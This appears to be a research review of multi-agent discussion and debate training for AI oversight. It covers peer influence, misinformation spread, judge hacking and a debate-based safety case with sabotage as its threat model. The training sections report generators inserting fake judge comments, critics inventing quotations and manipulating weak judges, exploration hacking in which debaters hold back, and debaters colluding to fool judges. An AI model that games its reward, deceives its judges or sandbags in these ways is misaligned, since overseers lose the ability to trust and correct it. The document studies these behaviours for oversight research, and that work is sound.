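| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
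| Answer with general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible explanation made all three models more likely to accept the falsehood, while empty text had the same effect on two but made DeepSeek less likely to accept it. GPT-4o's acceptance levels are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which its copies had already misled one another. They did not give a good explanation to a model that had started out wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether sound reasons would have been more persuasive.

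Exchanging reasons did not make the group's majority answer more accurate than reconsidering alone. The majority was right on 77.35 percent of the 4,900 questions in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the majority on 107 questions and misled it on another 107, and it required processing 57 percent more text.

### A wrong message against good evidence

A model with its own evidence should be harder to mislead. Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of models that work in sequence (*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, 2026). The first model sends an answer with its reasoning to the second, which also has the documents or database description it needs and gives the final answer. They compared the second model's answers with and without this message, using five models in the second role and five question sets.

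The second models got 297 of the 2,667 questions they had answered correctly without the message (11.1 percent) wrong when they received it. The rate reached 32 percent for one combination of model and collection. The average understates the effect of a wrong message because it includes questions that the first model got right. Gong and colleagues break down one case in which GPT-4o mini received wrong messages on 92 database queries it had to write. The number it got right fell from 17 without the messages to six with them.

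The listeners followed the messages rather than becoming confused. In 77 of 82 harmful revisions examined, the second model gave the same wrong answer as the first. The researchers also rewrote messages to reverse the conclusion while keeping the format and citations. Making a right conclusion wrong lowered accuracy, and making a wrong one right raised it, in all 11 combinations tested. The models could thus be corrected as well as misled, and the two effects nearly cancelled out over all questions. For models that had the evidence, a message changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95 percent confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3).

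These models evidently could not reliably ignore extra information, though in theory it cannot hurt a listener who is free to ignore it. Annotators read the reasoning behind 60 harmful revisions by two of the stronger models and found that the models nearly always cited the relevant evidence and then followed the message anyway. Presenting the message as "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's work made no significant difference, and letting the model answer first did not protect it either.

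A message with a wrong conclusion can still help. When Kimi K2.6 was the first model, its wrong messages lowered the listener's accuracy by 23 points on 18 questions that the listener could answer alone, but raised accuracy by 19 points on 69 questions that the listener could not. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning. An experiment that classifies messages only by their conclusions will therefore count some useful reasoning as misleading.

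### True and false background facts

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups in which no member intends to deceive. Three copies of a model discussed a question after one or more of them had read a short passage. In some runs the passage contained a false fact that pointed to a wrong answer, and in others it was true and supported the correct one. They could therefore compare how well true and false information spread from a single member.

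The difference was clearest on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions in which the model fills a blank with one of two words. Giving the true passage to one of the group's three members produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement seen when all three read it, while misinforming one member did only 25 to 28 percent of the damage done by misinforming all three. On factual questions the gap was smaller, and one of the three models tested showed none.

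Voting alone, without any persuasion, would produce a gap similar to the one here, where truth seems to spread about twice as well as falsehood. In the earlier example, three members are each right 80 percent of the time, and the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Replacing one member with one that always votes for the wrong answer lowers the majority's accuracy to 64 percent, which is 29 percent of the possible damage. Replacing one with a member that is always right raises it to 96 percent, which is 62 percent of the possible improvement. The correct vote has a larger proportional effect because the other members usually agree with it.

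To measure the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues took votes among copies that had read the same passages but never talked. Discussion helped mainly when the wrong answer would otherwise have won the vote. With one misinformed member, discussion was never significantly better than voting without it, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three misinformed members, discussion often did better, by as much as 24 points, though it did worse for Llama 3.3 on WinoGrande.

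The misinformed members had more chances to change minds than uninformed members did, because they disagreed with their peers far more often. But peers who disagreed with a misinformed member were no more likely to adopt its answer than peers who disagreed with an uninformed member. In the first exchange they were usually less likely to, partly because an uninformed member who disagreed with a peer tended to have the correct answer.

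### Making listeners more sceptical

If right and wrong messages are similarly persuasive, making a model less likely to change its answer will block corrections along with errors. Qu and colleagues tested two common instructions, averaging over prompts with and without job titles. Asking models to reason step by step lowered harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9 to 36.5 percent, but it also lowered beneficial revision under unanimous correct peers from 52.7 to 32.5 percent. Asking them to reflect again after hearing the peers lowered harmful revision to 41.2 percent and beneficial revision to 33.4 percent. The break-even point barely changed, from about 55 percent with no extra instruction to 53 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 55 percent with reflection.

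Hao and colleagues got a similar result when they predicted which copies of GPT-4o were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to think independently. Harmful changes in that group fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

Becker and colleagues had better results with a more specific warning, a sentence telling members that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three members had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of the group's vote by up to 18 points. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was significant. The warning may have worked better because a model can compare a passage with what it already knows, but has nothing to check when it sees only a vote.

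### Discussion with no net signal

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) mathematically model a group discussion, which they call a "debate". True and false messages are equally influential in their model. Each member assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each member increases an answer's weight by one for every member, itself included, that gave that answer.

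Let p be a member's belief in the correct answer, meaning the probability that it gives that answer. Let S be the total of its weights, n the size of the group and c the number of members that gave the correct answer. The weight on the correct answer is then S × p before the round, and the new belief is

p_new = (S × p + c) / (S + n).

If the members' beliefs average p, the expected value of c is n × p, so

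expected p_new = (S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair game goes up and down, but the gambler cannot expect to gain or lose by continuing to play.

Suppose each of five members assigns a weight of 3 to the correct answer and 2 to a wrong one, so each has a 60 percent belief in the correct answer. If four members answer correctly in the first round, the weights become 7 and 3, and the belief rises to 70 percent. If only two do, the weights become 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 50 percent. On average, three answer correctly, and the belief stays at 60 percent.

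In this example, members are nevertheless more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a correct one. Members that start with the wrong answer switch to the correct one 54 percent of the time, while members that start with the correct answer switch to the wrong one 36 percent of the time. Because more members start with the correct answer, each kind of switch makes up 21.6 percent of all answers, and accuracy stays the same. An 18-point gap between the two rates can therefore arise even when arguments have no bias towards the truth, so a rise in accuracy is a better test of that bias.

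Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate even if no member becomes less accurate. When five independent members each have a 60 percent chance of being right, their majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round of discussion, this falls to 66.7 percent. The five members now share the same belief, so all of them are misled if the first round happened to favour the wrong answer.

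Choi and colleagues found much the same in practice. When five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B voted without discussion, the vote was right on an average of 76.9 percent of questions across seven question sets. When each copy read all the others' answers, the vote was right 73.8 percent of the time after two rounds and 70.5 percent after five. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly the same from round to round.

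If the arguments themselves gave truth an advantage, belief in the correct answer would tend to drift upward. Choi and colleagues forced such a drift by using the answer key to stop any group member from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, the Qwen group's average accuracy was 82.9 percent instead of 70.8 percent. A real group would have no answer key, and the method also preserves lucky guesses, so 82.9 percent is best understood as an upper limit.

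However, individual accuracy can rise for reasons other than good arguments. In Hao and colleagues' groups, individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone, 44.5 percent after seeing the peers' answers and 45.9 percent after also seeing their reasons, so more than half of the gain from peers came without any arguments. A member can become more accurate simply by joining a majority that is usually right, and GPT-4o was very sensitive to how many peers were correct. On questions it had first got wrong, it ended up right 14 percent of the time when one of four peers was correct, 61 percent when two were and 89 percent when three were. Following the majority does not improve the group's vote, which already gives the majority's answer.

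### Training models to criticise usefully

Choi and colleagues' model leaves out what a member might learn by examining the arguments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a step in which each member reads the others' reasoning and distributes some extra weight, m, among the answers according to its own critique. If the critique is no better than the member's existing belief, the correct answer gets m × p of this weight on average. Let δ be the amount it gets beyond that. The expected change in belief is then

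δ / (S + m + n).

In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose the critique distributes two points. A critique with no insight gives the correct answer 1.2 of them on average. If the critique gives it 1.7, then δ is 0.5 and the belief rises by 0.5/12, or about 4.2 percentage points, to 64.2 percent. The same δ adds 2.6 percentage points in the second round and 1.9 in the third, because the weights have grown and new information counts for less. Meanwhile, the members' answers become more alike, which makes voting less useful. Liu and colleagues therefore expect discussion to help in the first few rounds and then stop helping or do harm. The formula does not guarantee that δ is positive, and misleading arguments could make it negative.

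To increase δ, Liu and colleagues trained models to judge between conflicting solutions. The model first writes several solutions to a mathematics problem. In the more successful version of the method, it then receives two of them in random order, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common. It criticises them and gives a final answer, and training rewards it only if that answer is correct. Training also rewards it for solving problems alone.

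The researchers then had five copies of a model with 4 billion parameters discuss problems from four mathematics tests for one round. They compared copies trained in this way with copies trained only to solve problems alone:

| Training | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving alone | 3.3% | 5.3% | 2.0 points |
| Solving and judging conflicting solutions | 2.2% | 9.4% | 7.2 points |

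Unlike the instructions to reason or reflect, this training reduced harmful revisions while increasing beneficial ones. It also raised the improvement of discussion over the initial majority vote from 0.1 points to 3.5. For a model with 8 billion parameters, discussion went from 0.6 points below the initial majority to 4.9 points above it. The extra training does not seem to explain all of the improvement, since the smaller model still did better in discussion than its rival after a shorter training run that used less computing.

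The skill transferred only weakly to other subjects. On questions about common sense, medicine and people's preferences, discussion raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, while it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for models trained only to solve problems alone. The training also depended on problems with known answers. The peers were honest copies of the same model, so the results do not show whether the training would help against a speaker trained to deceive.

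Even in mathematics, the smaller model lost 1.1 points through discussion on MATH500, the easiest of the four tests. One problem asked for a simpler form of (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. One of the five copies went on to find the coefficient of k, which the problem had not asked for, and answered 2. Other copies adopted its mistake over the next two rounds. Wrong solutions averaged about 7,100 tokens at the start, against 2,200 for correct ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the wrong ones dominated what the copies read.

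## Training models by debate, and what supervision would need

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only prompted models to debate or picked the best of several arguments. Training is a harder test. Picking can only select arguments the model already writes occasionally, but reinforcement learning, which gradually makes rewarded behaviour more common, can lead a model to arguments it would almost never have written at the start. It rewards winning arguments whether or not they are true, so if the judge has a weakness, the model will tend to learn to exploit it.

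This can happen quickly when no opponent objects. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models to solve primary-school mathematics problems. The reward came from a second model, the judge, which read each solution without knowing the correct answer. In one pairing, the judge accepted 68 percent of the model's answers to new problems before training and nearly all of them after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 9 percent.

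The wrong answers could look ordinary. A larger judge accepted a solution that correctly gave the number of pictures three people had drawn as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have exposed the error just by pointing to the last line.

### What a safety case would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what debate training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company whose AI agent does research in an offline data centre. Developers send the agent a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The case rests on four claims:

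1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, so that neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim is the one that depends on truth having an advantage. If falsehoods won as often as truths, good play would not be evidence of honesty. The first claim could still be true, but it would mean only that the agent was good at winning. The third would fail too, because continued debate training would no longer push the agent towards correct answers.

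The fourth claim is about the setting. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1 percent of them are bad, that is about ten bad actions. The sketch assumes the worst case, in which a hostile agent chose all ten to work together. The setting is safe only if sabotage would take more than ten bad actions.

To support the second claim, a developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an imaginary process in which judges examine every possible argument and counterargument, and that this process is right about most questions. Random mistakes by the judges should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. The researchers expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet, and they do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

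### Training on stories the judge cannot read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can help the judge. Michael described this experiment in his talk. The debaters, copies of Llama 3 8B, argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, had sided with consultants 72 percent of the time before the experiment, so the researchers trained it on earlier human verdicts to make it less agreeable.

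At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the debate from each, averaged the judge's final confidence in that side, and trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher average. They trained consultants in a similar way, but without an opponent. Neither kind of training used the correct answers.

The fully trained debater won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, while the version before this training won 31 percent. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained debater argued than when two copies of the earlier version did (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive, convincing the judge about half of the time, up from 36 percent, but the judge became no more accurate.

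By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants quoted 70 percent fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant, and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. When GPT-4o was brought in as a new judge, its ratings of successive versions of the debater closely tracked the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98). The two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), which suggests that consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

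However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Averaged over all stages of training, judges' accuracy was 77 percent after a debate, 75 percent after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68 percent after reading a single consultant. One-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. Training had apparently taught the debaters mainly to supply more evidence from the hidden text.

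### A generator and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained debaters on problems that the judge could see in full. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to act as both a generator, which wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic, which wrote a short critique of that solution. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the generator's final answer was correct and did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

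The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts that approved the solution, and the critic's was the share that did not. With six approvals, the generator got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained one generator without a critic and another with an answer key in place of the judge. Otherwise they used the key only to measure results.

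They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to correctness:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge approves TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones.

Suppose a generator writes 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones, and the judge approves 63 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The generator's average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is about 0.53. If the generator learns to make all its solutions sound more convincing, the judge might approve 68 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The reward would rise to 0.95 and the MCC would fall to 0.15, even though the generator solved no more problems than before.

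The generator without a critic followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. At its peak, accuracy on new problems was 72.63 percent without a critic, 74.74 percent with one and 77.30 percent with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers:

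(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is imprecise because the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. If that figure were one point lower, the result would be 57 percent; if it were one point higher, the result would be 37 percent. The researchers calculate a 99.9 percent probability that the critic raised the peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

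The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop training there. But some of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator. Training a generator equally slowly without a critic would show how much the critic contributed.

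The generators' outputs are better evidence that the critic mattered. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90 percent of cases by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60 percent. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Generators trained with a critic still took shortcuts, but they did not learn to insert fake comments.

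In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Correct solutions evidently received more reward than wrong ones, so the generator learned to ignore the instruction. But when the judge was weakened, a critic instructed to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge kept accepting them.

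### A critic that wins too easily

All these results depend on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the generator writes, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, and the generator has nothing to learn from.

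The researchers concluded that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. This matters as much as the gain in accuracy, because an opponent is supposed to protect a weak judge by exposing the other side's tricks, but here the opponent's own tricks decided nearly every debate.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The drawback of a limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. This may be tolerable for competition problems, but a flaw in a long research paper could easily need more space.

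Even within the limits, the critic did not become honest. It learned to point out real gaps in the generator's reasoning, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour in critics instructed to confirm correct solutions and in critics instructed to make the strongest case against every solution.

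In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team argues that the critic doesn't need to be honest, because a developer would keep only the generator's first answer after training. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who defends clients whether or not they are guilty. But the critics the team trained used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw. The team admits that this does not inspire confidence, and that the word limit may be suppressing substantive objections along with the tricks.

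A weaker judge made the problem worse. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator respond with a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, although the rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations.

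The critic's ability to recognize correct solutions did not make it good at persuading this judge. When the researchers rewarded it for telling correct solutions from wrong ones, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

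It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic, so the team considers it essential to train both roles together. But the paper also cites an experiment that used best-of-N selection instead of training, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

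Another team trained debaters at about the same time, and its judge became less accurate even as the solutions improved. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved competition problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In debates with a rebuttal, the critic would first call the solution correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

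The comparison is based on a single run of each method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also points out that this model could already solve most of the problems, and that the other team had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit.

A solver can learn from a judge that is usually wrong, as long as correct solutions receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones. Correct solutions then receive five times as much reward on average, so training favours them. Yet if 80 percent of the solutions are correct, the judge's verdict is right only about 28 percent of the time.

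Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should compare methods by this difference in reward instead of by judge accuracy. Their measure is

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge chooses the correct answer when the speaker argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge chooses the wrong answer when the speaker argues for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

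A judge can believe everything and still be accurate if the speaker happens to be honest, but its agent score difference is zero because both of its probabilities are 1. The harsh judge in the example, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, would have a difference of 1.61. A high score therefore indicates a good incentive to be truthful, but not reliable verdicts.

The researchers tried the measure on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The speakers were stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of which had a calculator. The table uses a variant of the score that cannot exceed 2:

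| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One speaker, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but most of its score reflects what the judge already believed, since the judge alone scored 1.24. Consultancy did far worse than a single speaker the judge could not question, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that asking questions leaves the judge open to manipulation. But the consultants also had different instructions, under which their arguments did not have to be correct.

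The researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration. It compares the rewards for honest and dishonest arguments that models wrote on request, so it cannot show which arguments models would learn to make through training.

### Rules that the models never learned

The proofs for prover-estimator debate leave open whether training will find the right strategies, so Guan and Hou tested this with questions about the QuALITY stories. A stronger model, in place of a human, judged the last subclaim. The researchers trained the estimator to give probabilities that matched such judgements, and the prover to find subclaims that the estimator had got wrong. Little of what the theory assumes came true:

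| The theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | They did not reliably improve, and accuracy stayed near 60 percent |
| Subclaims support the main claim | They drifted away from it |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's errors | The prover hardly changed |
| The final check gives a reliable reward | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

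Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not guarantee that models can learn the intended behaviour, and they attribute the failure to the structure of the problem rather than to scale. The evidence for ruling out scale is weak, because their main models had one billion parameters, the largest had eight billion, and they list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. In a published transcript, the prover could not break a question into related parts, and the estimator's probabilities were all near one half.

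The prover hardly changed during training, so it learned neither honesty nor obfuscation. This is a reason to doubt the safety case's first claim, that training can teach models to play well. The experiment does not test the second claim, that models that play well are honest.

### How far behind the judge can be

A supervisor would also want to know how much weaker a judge can be than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* for debate and three other games in which one model oversees another. They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, then compared these ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers.

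The debates used 20 questions from each of four collections. In three of them, judges with higher general ratings were more accurate, while stronger debaters made little difference. This is partly reassuring, because stronger debaters did not mislead the judge more. But they did not help either, unlike in Khan and colleagues' study.

From these trends, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful oversight when the opponent leads by 400 points, meaning people would prefer its answers about ten times out of eleven. The overseer could work through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The chance was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape attempt.

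Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is close to guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half of the time. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but random players almost never win those. The figure is also an extrapolation, since only 274 points separated the weakest and strongest models in the study. Those models followed prompts and were not trained to win.

The gap between judge and model may matter less than how good the judge is. Wang compared the two explanations across 12 pairings of a judge and a model in training, all without a critic. The better a judge was at telling correct from wrong solutions at the start, the less the model eventually fooled it (a rank correlation of −0.69). In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if the gap determined how quickly a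 model fools its judge. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised.

The DeepMind team expects current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the debate rules and audit the results. This would make it easier to use a capable judge at scale, but the safety case requires evidence that the judge reproduces human judgement without large systematic errors. The word-limit experiments show how much damage a single systematic error can do.

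### Debaters that do not try to win

A good judge is not enough if the debaters hold back. A model can hold back through exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that training would reward so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use certain strong counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Training would then appear complete even though the model could debate much better.

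*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests several ways to check whether a debater is holding back. In one, the developer keeps one debater fixed and trains its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that debater was probably not holding back. The researchers say they do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

A plateau in training is not enough to support the safety case. The DeepMind team matched earlier and later versions of its generator and critic against each other and found that both had stopped improving by about 40 percent of the way through training. Yet accuracy had levelled off below what the same model reached with the answer key. This could mean that training got stuck, in which case the safety case's first claim fails, or that this judge gave the generator no reason to improve further, in which case the second fails.

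The debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge. The DeepMind team warns that models already somewhat misaligned could easily do this. It proposes starting debate training while models are still well enough aligned not to collude, and relying on competition for reward to keep them from learning to collude. A developer would then need separate evidence that the model was that well aligned at the start, because colluding debaters could stage a debate that looks real.
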